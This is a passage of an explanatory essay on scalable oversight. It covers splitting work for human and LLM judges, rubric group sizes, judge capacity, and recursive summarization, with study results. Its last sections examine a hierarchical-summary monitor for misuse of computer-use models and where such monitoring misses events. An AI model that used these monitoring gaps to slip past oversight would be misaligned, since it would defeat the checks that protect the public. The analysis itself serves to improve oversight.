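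People could not tell in advance which split would help them. When they compared two splits without doing the repair, they preferred the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given a few examples, picked it 78.1% of the time. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) describes a similar gap between what people prefer and what helps them, in a test of AI-written explanations of Python error messages. Programmers viewed the explanations favorably, but the explanations didn't reliably help them fix more errors, fix them faster or need fewer attempts.

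Splitting also helped AI judges, though their accuracy started very low. On one set of problems, GPT-4 correctly assessed 10.2% of its own programs when they were whole and 42.9% when they were split. Fewer than a fifth of those programs were correct, so a judge that rejected every program would have been right more than 80% of the time.

Wen and colleagues say they did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some reason for concern about such errors. It followed people supervising AI coding agents through 71 instances of tasks with silent defects. Participants had to notice a mismatch, get it corrected and verify the correction. They sometimes failed even when they had revealing evidence in front of them, but they did better in a second round.

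More recent work on decomposition has mostly moved away from checking finished solutions. *DecompRL* (2026) trains models to split contest problems into functions to make them solvable by models. Each function gets a separate request that includes descriptions of the others. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, split up the decisions that a person makes before the work starts. For example, when a user asks for a website in one line, the system breaks the request into a tree of small choices. It asks the user to select or rank options, or to say they don't know or don't care. It revises the rest of the tree after each answer and finally writes a requirements document.

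Zhou and colleagues report improvements of up to 54% in the share of the user's requirements that the document satisfied. The 54% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 0.359 with ordinary conversation to 0.554. But Google's own coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, and the improvement over that score is about 19%. In the main experiment, a language model also played the non-expert user, and it had the full list of requirements. A real official often doesn't know what they want until somebody asks, and may then answer wrongly.

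### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

Ought had earlier tested a harder form of the idea, in which people who each had very little time also had to produce the solution. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. A player worked for ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem from the website Project Euler, leaving notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player who had never seen the problem then took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody computed the right answer. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) explains that the time limit was strict but that players did not have to decompose anything.

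A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. In the relay, 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, though the work was spread unevenly and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person. They didn't test this directly, and players might have improved with practice.

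The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. One line of their code wrongly set the first digit of a number to "False", and it was still there when the last player finished. Every player could read that line, but ten minutes wasn't enough to understand the problem and the program well enough to see the mistake. On other problems the relay worked as intended. In three attempts at the problem Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the answer.

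One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but had no clear next step. Reading it could take the whole turn. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the larger problem. Some players realized this and spent their turns tidying the notes for whoever came next. Goldhaber, who led the project, thought little could be concluded about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the poor result.

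AI research agents now work in a similar way, but software prepares the handover. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), every worker starts each trial afresh, given the task, its assignment, its current candidate solution, and the score and error messages from the last trial. An adviser that chooses the experiments sees a summary of evidence from all the workers. The full record exists, but nobody has to read it, which avoids the ten-page document. However, the whole process then depends on what the software puts into the summary.

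### Wentworth's case against factoring

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the relay failed for general reasons. In a deliberately one-sided essay of August 2022, Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing intellectual work, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen this. The usual objection is that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, whereas copies of one helpful person would not. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, and that organizations fail anyway because coordination and people who can translate between specialties are scarce.

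Wentworth's best example is a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs but not the law, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. An owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the pair. People could have made money by closing that gap for centuries, and Wentworth sees no general method for doing so. An engineer who commented on the essay had a similar experience designing hardware. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their understanding overlaps. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and a person who knows only about lasers won't think of it. The engineer expected that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

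Wentworth accepted that some problems factor well, such as those solved on production lines. But a scheme for aligning AI by decomposition has to split subproblems at every level. A single subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial could ruin the result.

Several commenters thought the comparison with companies proved less than Wentworth believed. Wei Dai said that economic theories of why firms are inefficient all assume that people have different interests, and that most of the inefficiency disappears from the models without that assumption. Real institutions also have to limit how many people they use, while a system of AI copies could add as many coordinators as needed. Wentworth answered that startups of about twenty people, who mostly did share a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter agreed, describing a shared house during the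 pandemic where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules until they put a price on each person's exposure to the virus. They had needed a way to convey how much something mattered to each of them, which goodwill alone didn't provide. Dai granted the point about information but still saw no explanation of why shared goals and unlimited free labor would not be enough. Dai was still skeptical of the scheme for other reasons.

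Before anyone played the relay, the safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that it would go badly, estimating that one hard problem would take over fifty times as long as it would take one person. Shah was more optimistic than Wentworth about decomposition but expected the same outcome, so the relay can't do much to settle their disagreement. Shah's main argument was that people in a bureaucracy must each learn how to work together, whereas developers who use one model for every role have to work out a protocol only once. Wentworth accepted this and said that somebody should therefore be testing such protocols on people now. Shah also noted that repeated amplification would yield something far larger than any human bureaucracy. This didn't persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

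Wentworth raised another problem that matters for judges. Suppose a worker deep in the tree returns a wrong answer with a gripping argument. The next worker up has little time and passes it on, and so does the next. Even if every worker is honest, the arguments that reach the top of a very large tree will be the ones workers are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are true.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how far decomposition can go under good conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time. The solution took over a million steps, and a model that gets 1% of steps wrong can expect to fail within about a hundred. The system made each subtask as small as possible, had models vote on every step and flagged suspect outputs, and it made no mistakes. But people have long known how to break this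 puzzle into moves, and Wentworth considers finding the breakdown the hard part. Voting would also have done little for Ought's judges, who tended to err in the same direction.

Wentworth's evidence is mostly about producing work. Judging a claim tree is easier in one respect, because one expert has seen the whole argument and chosen where to divide it. I find the objection much weaker there, but it still applies. The fault in the China argument was like the engineer's laser problem because judges needed to know something their step didn't contain. In a claim tree, the rebuttal can supply that information.

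### How large to make a step, and what a rebuttal may contain

The size of a step depends on how much reasoning it needs, and only loosely on its length. Ought's judges read a few hundred characters and still got confused. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains judges of AI reasoning, offers useful rules for dividing that reasoning into chunks: each chunk should serve one purpose and follow one unbroken line of logic, and a new chunk should begin when the purpose changes. The China claim combines at least three claims: that the reviewer was glad, that the political statement was the reason, and that the film had spread despite a ban. If the expert had been required to support each one separately, the second would have had no support, and judges would almost certainly have noticed.

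Judges can also write down the evidence before they decide. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested this on AI judges that tend to pick a side when the evidence about a claim conflicts, even though their instructions allow them to report a conflict. One call listed the evidence for and against the claim, and a second call gave the verdict with that list in view. This roughly halved the failure rate, though one of the four judges didn't improve and the cost varied by model. The list won't by itself show what evidence is missing. To find that, the judge could go through the claim phrase by phrase and note which listed item supports each phrase.

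Steps can also be too small. If the evidence is spread over two paragraphs, the judge should get both, even if that breaks the length limit. If judges spend most of their time working out what the question means, as the relay players did, splitting the argument has added more work than it removed. A developer can check for this by timing a few judges and scoring them on steps with known answers. Asking judges which version they prefer can't replace this test, since Wen and colleagues' programmers were bad at predicting what would help them.

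Rebutters need to be able to make claims in their own words, including the claim that something is missing. Suppose the town official's assistant argues that a study found modest costs, so the costs here will be modest. A rebutter who could only quote would have to offer the sentence on page 21 about eighty-year-old pipes, and a judge who didn't know that pipes matter wouldn't see why it was relevant. A useful rebuttal would say that the study covered towns with modern pipes, that page 21 describes most of the local pipes as eighty years old, and that the argument doesn't address the difference. To write that, the rebutter needs access to the whole report and permission to bring in material from outside the step.

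A critic who is free to explain an objection can also mislead the judge. If one bad step is enough to reject a whole tree of arguments, a single persuasive but false rebuttal is enough to reject a true claim. Ought therefore suggested that each rebuttal should include supporting quotations and be open to rebuttal itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes a different check for AI judges of code. An examiner, who may not comment on quality, first lists facts about the program, including whether tests exist and what they cover. The roles that argue for and against the program must then argue from that list, so a critic can cite it when tests are missing. But if the examiner of the official's report leaves out the pipes, the critic can't mention them. The critic should therefore also be able to add entries to the list, each with a page number that somebody can check.

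## Choosing how many verdicts to ask of one judge

A critic and a judge each need the whole report to find the old pipes, so the official might divide only the verdicts. One judge could then answer all sixty questions, or sixty judges could answer one each.

Such questions usually come from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the output should meet. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) wrote one for AI agents that test a network's security by breaking into it. They began with broad requirements, such as keeping to the agreed scope of the test, and split them until each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent had left a particular machine alone. Their judge model answered one question per call, using tools to search the record of the agent's actions. The best model scored 0.83 against human experts on F1, which combines precision and recall. Caldwell and colleagues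 did not compare one question per call with any other number.

### Separating decision load from computation

Fifteen judges with four questions each use more computation than one judge with sixty, so they might do better simply because they cost more. Akinwande and colleagues designed their experiment to tell the two explanations apart. They compared four arrangements, always with the same judge model and the same material. For the official's sixty questions, with *B* as the budget of one ordinary call, the arrangements would look like this:

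| Arrangement | Calls | Verdicts per call | Budget per call | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 60 | *B* | *B* |
| Single judge, full budget | 1 | 60 | 15*B* | 15*B* |
| Pooled opinions | 15 | 60 | *B* | 15*B* |
| Divided panel | 15 | 4 | *B* | 15*B* |

The full-budget judge and the divided panel have the same total budget and the same budget per verdict (*B*/4). They differ only in decision load, so if the panel does better, extra computation can't be the reason. Pooled opinions use as much computation as the panel, but they repeat the work instead of dividing it.

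Akinwande and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with experts using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which judge and expert agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

The tests used three datasets with expert labels: AI attempts to replicate published research, AI-written legal work, and reports of clinical trials. The table shows kappa for several Claude models, of which Haiku is the weakest and Opus the strongest. Each call in the divided panel handled one criterion on the replication and clinical tasks and four on the legal task.

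| Task | Judge | Single | Single, full budget | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication, 116 criteria | Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Replication, 116 criteria | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Replication, 116 criteria | Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Legal work | Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Legal work | Haiku 4.5 | 0.338 | 0.381 | 0.436 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.458 |
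| Clinical trials, 22 questions | Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

Opus 4.8 had the largest gain, on the replication task. If the submission met half the criteria and the judge accepted half, a kappa of 0.789 would mean about 12 wrong verdicts out of 116, compared with about 23 for either single judge.

The token budgets on this task matched less closely than the design suggests. The full-budget judge could write up to 8,000 tokens for all 116 verdicts, or about 69 each, while each call in the panel could write up to 1,500 for its one verdict. A bare yes or no needs only a few tokens, so the panel probably left most of its allowance unused. But the panel read the submission 116 times, while the single judge read it once. The pooled-opinions arrangement would be the natural control for this rereading, but the main comparisons on the expert-graded datasets use only the other three.

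The overload explanation also fits the results imperfectly. With only 8 criteria, the plain single judge scored 0.631, hardly better than with 116, while the panel scored 0.748. The full-budget judge did decline as criteria were added, from 0.708 to 0.598. Eight criteria may already overload Opus 4.8 on this material, or answering one question at a time may also help for some other reason.

A better-organized single call can match dividing the criteria among several calls until the criteria become numerous. Akinwande and colleagues had a single judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each criterion. On legal work, this did as well as dividing the criteria (0.614 against 0.611 for Sonnet). On the replication task with Opus 4.8, judging criteria in groups of four beat the table by 0.019 at 16 criteria and by 0.173 at 116. Sonnet did best at 16 criteria as a plain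 single judge, scoring 0.772, compared with 0.691 with the table and 0.650 in groups of four.

The gains on legal work were smaller. The judge received the full source contract, typically about 34,000 tokens long. Experienced lawyers had supplied the correct answers. A single Opus 4.8 judge scored 0.672 with four criteria per call, 0.685 with twelve and 0.538 with twenty. Dividing the full set of criteria improved on the two single judges' scores by 0.043 and 0.027, gains barely distinguishable from zero across the thirteen tasks.

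On clinical trials, dividing the questions into smaller groups helped only Haiku. The 22 questions ask whether a trial's methods could have biased its result, and the experts could point to a single supporting paragraph for only 13% of their answers. Haiku improved steadily as groups shrank from eight questions to one. Sonnet scored slightly lower at every group size than with all 22 questions at once. With the questions divided, Opus 4.8 scored 0.053 lower than the full-budget single judge, a loss large enough to distinguish from zero.

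Dividing the items gave no benefit when the judge could check each one by reading it. Opus 4.8 reviewed up to 64 code changes in one call and got better at telling sound changes from defective ones as the number grew. Splitting the 64 among four calls made it slightly worse at this. When Sonnet checked thirty simple biographical facts against a Wikipedia article, dividing them made almost no difference (0.638 against 0.634 with the full budget).

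Overload also makes judges easier to sway by presentation, although an opposing advocate protects better than division when the persuasion targets each criterion separately.

### The capacity formula

Akinwande and colleagues interpret their results with a formula for the chance that a judge flags a real failure *k*:

Pr(judge flags *k* | *k* is a failure) = ρₖ · *g*(*b*/*n*) · *h*(*n*)

The first term, ρₖ, is the chance that the evidence could expose the failure. It is different from the ρ used earlier for how much more frequent a question becomes. The second term, *g*, depends on the budget per verdict (the call's budget *b* divided by its *n* verdicts) and never falls as that budget grows. The third term, *h*(*n*), is the effect of decision load. It stays near 1 until *n* reaches the judge's capacity, then falls.

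Suppose ρ is 0.9 for the flaw in the cost estimate, and a judge with all sixty questions has *g* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.6. The chance of catching the flaw is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49%. A larger budget could raise *g* to 1, but the chance would be only 54%. Dividing the questions could raise *h* to 1 as well, which would bring the chance to 90%.

A helper who sees only page 9 has a ρ of zero for this flaw. Dividing the material can therefore lower ρ, whereas dividing the verdicts raises *h* without changing ρ. Neither method raises ρ when the judge doesn't understand the chemistry. On a second replication submission, with 174 criteria, dividing the verdicts raised Sonnet's kappa from 0.046 to 0.165, which is still close to chance.

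To test the formula, Akinwande and colleagues had Haiku check lists of multiplications for planted errors. With 16 tokens per verdict, kappa fell from 0.645 for 8 verdicts to 0.516 for 32. With 128 tokens, it fell from 0.839 to 0.615. The larger budget therefore raised kappa about half as much for 32 verdicts as for 8. The product of a budget term and a load term accounted for 91% of the variation in kappa.

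However, *h* can change for the same judge depending on how a developer asks for the verdicts. On the same kind of arithmetic, Haiku made no mistakes in lists of up to 64 items when it had a large budget and was told to work through every item in turn.

The formula also leaves out sound work that the judge wrongly rejects. When Sonnet judged all 174 criteria of the second submission in one call and had to report its evidence, it said it had checked only 16% of them. It still flagged every real failure, because it rejected nearly everything, including 74% of the criteria that the submission met. Taken literally, the formula predicts that an overloaded judge will flag fewer failures. It makes more sense as the chance that the judge really examines a criterion. Whether the judge passes or fails a criterion it hasn't examined depends on its default.

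### When smaller groups do worse

Asking one question per call is not always best, even though it puts the least load on the judge. When Sonnet graded the 116 replication criteria in groups of 32, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion per call and 0.70 for all of them together. The groups of 32 also used about one twenty-third as many input tokens as single criteria, because the judge read the submission 4 times instead of 116. Since the judge scored higher with fewer readings, the panel's gains are unlikely to come simply from rereading.

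The 0.86 comes from one judge on one submission, and scores on that submission vary a good deal between runs. Sonnet as a plain single judge scored 0.70 in this comparison and between 0.55 and 0.59 in others on the same submission. The result is decent evidence that asking a medium-sized group of questions together can match asking them one at a time, at a much lower cost, but it is weak evidence for 32 in particular.

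Larger groups may help because neighboring criteria show the judge what standard to apply. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found something like this with learners' essays that human raters had scored on six traits. Two of three judge models were about 6 percentage points more accurate when they read the whole rubric than when they took one trait at a time. Both had been scoring the essays too low, and seeing all the traits made them less harsh. The third did not improve.

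Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting single criteria. One call broke a criterion into two to four smaller checks, the judge answered each from the full material, and a further call combined the answers without rereading the material. Splitting made results worse in seven of eleven combinations of dataset and judge, and better in three. It raised Sonnet's kappa by 0.118 on the first replication submission, but lowered kappa by 0.097 for Sonnet and 0.152 for Opus 4.8 on legal work, and by 0.174 for Sonnet on clinical trials.

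In the clinical trials, the correct answer was sometimes "no information". Haiku gave that answer for 29% of questions before the splitting and 18% afterwards. A trial report may contain something relevant to each small check without settling the original question, so the combined answer can sound more definite than the evidence allows. Splitting works when the smaller checks together are equivalent to the original criterion, which isn't true of most criteria that call for judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) provides weak further evidence that splitting can be unhelpful, since presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement among judge models on two datasets.

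### Short rubrics, long records and human examiners

With short rubrics, it rarely matters whether a judge assesses the criteria separately or together. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three fast, inexpensive models on nine sets of material, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays, with an average of about five criteria per item. They made 27 comparisons between asking about one criterion per call and asking about the whole rubric at once. In 16, the difference was reliably within five percentage points, 7 were inconclusive, and 4 showed a clear difference, two in each direction. This is consistent with Akinwande and colleagues' finding that dividing the work helps only when it exceeds a judge's capacity, which five criteria on a short text seldom do.

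Long material can sharply reduce the number of verdicts a judge can handle in one call. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 human verdicts on whether AI outputs met particular criteria. Some outputs were research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and others were records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400. Asking for several verdicts per call saved computation but reduced accuracy. The losses were mostly small on the reports but large on the coding records, even with only two to five criteria per call. A criterion about tool use may require the judge to inspect every tool call in the record, so five such criteria can mean five searches through the whole record. The number of criteria is therefore a poor measure of the judge's load unless one also knows how much of the material each criterion touches.

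Human examiners seem to have a similar limit. Paravattil and Wilby (2019), in *Optimizing assessors’ mental workload in rater-based assessment*, reviewed six studies of examiners who score students in medicine and other health fields. In one, examiners who rated two aspects of a performance noticed more relevant behavior, distinguished better between students and agreed more with one another than examiners who rated seven. A later study with experienced examiners also found that they agreed more when they rated only two aspects. In the study most similar to sharding, three examiners each rated two of six competencies, and their ratings were more reliable and came with more feedback than those of examiners who rated all six. But most of these studies measured consistency between examiners, who can agree and still be wrong, and none detected a drop in mental workload.

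The number of items on a form may matter less than the number of different things to watch for. Another study in the review found no difference in accuracy between checklists of 20 and 40 yes-or-no items, although average accuracy was 86%, high enough to hide small effects. However, according to *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, examiners experienced a greater load with a checklist of more than 20 items than with a subjective rating scale.

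Another reason to separate criteria is the *halo effect*, in which a good or bad impression on one point affects the scores on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared this effect in twelve judge models and in human graders on two sets of student essays. On both sets, the typical model showed a weaker halo effect than either human grader. The effect is therefore at least as good a reason to divide a rubric among people as among models.

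### Finding the group size for a given judge

The official can start by sorting the sixty questions. Suppose forty are about whether a cited study exists or contains a particular figure. A judge can check these by reading, so they can probably be grouped into a few calls. The other twenty, such as whether the evidence supports the recommendation for this town, require the judge to connect distant parts of the report, so these are the ones to test.

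The test needs several reports with expert answers, such as those from the audit described earlier. The judge grades the same reports with one, four, ten and all twenty questions per call, while everything else stays the same. It should also answer all twenty in a single call with a larger budget and a table of quotations. If that call does as well as the small groups, the official doesn't need to divide the questions.

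Each group size needs several runs with the questions shuffled, to show how much the scores vary by chance. The comparison should also treat each report as one observation, because verdicts on the same report tend to go wrong together. Sonnet's gain over the full-budget judge on legal work looked reliable across individual verdicts, but not across the thirteen tasks. The official can then choose the largest group that is not clearly worse than the best, counting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items separately. The choice should be confirmed on reports not used to make it.

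The right number of criteria per call depends on the judge. On legal work, accuracy began to fall at about twelve for Sonnet and about twenty for Opus 4.8. A developer who switches models should therefore repeat the test, and may find that the new judge can handle more.

Agreement among judges is no substitute for expert answers. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a procedure for clarifying rubrics made judge models agree with one another more often on one dataset but brought them no closer to human ratings.

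Average accuracy can also hide unstable verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models grade the same 2,000 items per task in different random batches of 25. Moving items to new batches changed 11–22% of decisions on harmful comments and short student answers, but barely affected the models' overall ability to tell the categories apart. One model marked a student's answer correct when it stood alone but only partly correct in two of three batches, with high confidence each time. The other items' texts and the model's own earlier verdicts both contributed to the changes. Somewhat larger models changed fewer decisions (6–15%), and only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed on an easy task, rating reviews.

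These items were unrelated, unlike the questions about a single report, so the percentages may not carry over. Xie and Alanwar also cite Pipal and colleagues, who found that batches of 25 to 100 items reduced most current models' accuracy by less than two points. Both findings can be true, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but a change still matters to an official who cares about that one verdict. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt, and the soundness of the cost estimate should be judged in a separate call.

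Separate calls need not be very expensive. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, one criterion per call took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judge writes something about every criterion whether the calls are separate or combined. With long documents, rereading the text makes up more of the cost. Many providers charge less for text that repeats the opening of an earlier request, so the document should come first and the question last. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text, so with one of their judges they paid full price for the text on almost every call.

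The form of the answer also matters. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judge models agreed with people about 20 percentage points more often when they could only say whether a research report met a criterion than when they could also give partial credit. Much of that gain probably comes from having fewer options, because a random guess is right half the time with two equally common answers and a third of the time with three. Yes-or-no answers are easier to audit, but the judge must mark a half-met criterion as either met or unmet.

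### Whether the checklist measures quality

A judge can match the experts on every criterion and still be unable to tell which of two outputs is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected the lawyers' grades that Akinwande and colleagues used as correct answers. A model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality. For each task, the 51 lawyers either scored the documents against an expert's rubric or compared them in pairs. The document intended to be better won 66.9% of the direct comparisons, but rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The two documents tied on about three-quarters of the single-criterion comparisons. A direct comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

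Some of this may reflect a preference for length. The better documents were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in direct comparisons was associated with length. The rubrics may also have covered different qualities from the ones that separated the three levels. Even so, the official would be wrong to treat the total of sixty answers as a measure of the report's quality.

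The judge can instead work through the checklist before giving an overall verdict. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) tested a judge that compared pairs of answers. On content-generation tasks, its agreement with people (kappa) was 0.49 without criteria and 0.79 when it graded the answers on all the criteria and then gave an overall verdict in the same call. The official could do the same with two competing reports, and use the checklist results to see where each report fails.

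## Giving evaluators summaries of material too long to read

So far, each judge of a divided rubric has received the complete report. That stops working when the material would take days to read, like a novel, a customer's whole history with an AI system, or the ninety studies behind the official's report, which might run to two thousand pages. Somebody has to shorten such material before an evaluator can judge it. A common method is *recursive summarization*:

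1. Cut the text into passages.
2. Have a model summarize each passage.
3. Join neighboring summaries and have the model summarize them together.
4. Keep joining and summarizing until one summary remains.

The evaluator compares each summary only with the text one level below it. That text is a passage of the original at the first level and a set of summaries at every level above. In the official's case, a first-level summary could cover one section of a study, a second-level summary a whole study, and the third-level summary all ninety studies. Whoever checks the third-level summary would read the ninety short study summaries instead of the studies themselves.

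### Summaries of whole novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this at OpenAI on books averaging more than 100,000 words. Their GPT-3 models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarized these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and usually reached a summary of the whole book after two more rounds. They also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level as context for later passages.

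People trained the model one step at a time. They wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to train it further through RLHF. A person took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary, but a single step took less than a fiftieth of that time.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and a little over 15% scored 5, but on average they scored well below the human summaries.

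The ratings of whole-book summaries were also lower than the ratings of any individual step, so someone who saw only the step ratings would have thought the summaries better than readers of the books did. People judge each level's summaries against the text produced at the level below, including any mistakes in it. For example, in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model summarized this as a marriage proposal because it had seen too little of the chapter. A person checking the next level up would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

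Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original text when the lower-level summaries were confusing or contradictory. They found the idea appealing but left it for later, because their models could process only a little text at once and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' task.

Other faults could arise without a clear mistake at any step. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary leaves it out. The summaries often confused characters and read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

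The evaluators were also less reliable at higher levels, agreeing with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Each round of training also changed the lower-level summaries, and so changed the material to be summarized at higher levels. Training on every level did no better than training on only the first dozen or so passages of each book and the one summary that combined them.

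### A decisive detail at three levels

Suppose that the study behind the official's cost estimate mentions in one sentence that it covered only towns with modern pipes. If each level of summary keeps this detail with probability 0.9, the chance that it reaches the official is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 0.73. The official would miss it more than a quarter of the time, although every summarizer involved keeps nine details out of ten. The official also needs to know that the local pipes are old. If that fact has to pass through three levels of its own, both facts arrive with a probability of only 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. To get a single detail through three levels 95% of the time, each level would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.983.

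The calculation assumes that the levels are independent and that each keeps the same share of details. In practice, a summarizer keeps some kinds of detail much more often than others. One that keeps 90% of details overall might keep nearly every main result but only half the qualifications. A qualification would then have a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of getting through all three levels to the top summary. A developer should therefore measure retention separately for each kind of detail that could change a verdict.

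### Measurements of what summaries lose

*KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on memory for AI assistants, cites an audit that measured such losses. Compressing 2,000 facts about 37-fold in one pass made 60% of them unrecoverable. In a separate test, three successive rounds of compression lost 54% of a project's constraints. If each round lost the same share of the constraints that remained, each kept about 0.77 of them, well below the 0.9 assumed above.

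Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, asked whether giving each agent less to read makes up for adding levels. Suppose an agent that receives *b* items keeps each one with probability *C* · *b*^(−δ), so that items crowd each other out. With *k* levels and *N* = *b*ᵏ items in total, an item reaches the top with probability

(*C* · *b*^(−δ))ᵏ = *C*ᵏ · *N*^(−δ).

The crowding term depends only on the total number of items, so smaller batches don't reduce it. Each extra level multiplies the result by *C*. From 600 records of AI research agents, He estimated *C* at 0.57, which implies that two levels deliver 57% of what one level would, and three levels 33%.

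Those percentages come from a formula and one measured step, since He did not observe a three-level system. The step was also a harsh test, because it counted a search result as kept only if the agent's next turn named it, and an agent may rightly ignore a useless result. The formula is more convincing than the value of *C*. It suggests using no more levels than the material's length requires, though He also found that having some levels reduces the errors from below that can enter the top agent's context.

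Summaries also get things wrong. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists changed quantities, reversed causes and reordered events as typical distortions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortions accumulate when models repeatedly process their own output, mainly in chains of translations. For *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), Ou and Lapata checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. In the ordinary layered summary, 59% of the claims were correct, 27% contradicted the book and 14% had no basis in it. When a model instead read as much of the book as it could at once, 60% of the claims in its summary were correct.

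Even a single level of summary can change a decision. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two AI models read 300 company filings and judge from each whether the company's outlook was good, neutral or bad. The models then judged the same companies from summaries about 4% as long. The judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings, compared with 7.0% when the models read the original again. The judgment from the full filing may be wrong, so these figures measure only how closely judgments from the summaries match those from the originals.

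The summaries often left out qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back, the models returned to their original judgment in 37% of the cases where it had changed. They did so in only 16–19% of those cases when the same number of other missing facts was added instead. A summary could likewise drop the qualification about modern pipes from the official's cost estimate.

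### Monitoring how people use an AI system

Anthropic uses two levels of summary to look for misuse of its Claude models when they operate a computer by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system. Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. For example, a request to click a button could come from somebody testing a website or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and a classifier that looks at one interaction at a time can't distinguish the two.

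At the first level, a model summarizes one interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. At the second level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user. It then writes a second summary that describes the kinds of use, analyzes possible harms, assigns a harm category and cites representative interactions. Human reviewers start with the second summary. If they agree that it suggests misuse, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

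The system caught advertising spam on online marketplaces. It also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover, because the model had instructions to watch for harmful behavior beyond the list.

Staff compared first-level summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries with minor faults. Sumers and colleagues say second-level summaries are harder to assess because they draw more abstract conclusions, but found them highly reliable in practice.

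They call the method early research and don't estimate how much misuse it misses. Their procedure could hardly have produced an estimate, because reviewers opened the originals only when the second-level summary looked suspicious. If a user's misuse was missing from that summary, both the system and the reviewer would have treated the user as innocent.

The method probably works better for detecting repeated behavior than single events. If 2% of first-level summaries are seriously incomplete, a user with 300 interactions will have about six incomplete summaries. Missing six visits would not hide a click farm, but one of the six could be the only time the user tried to buy something dangerous.

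### Compressing a body of research

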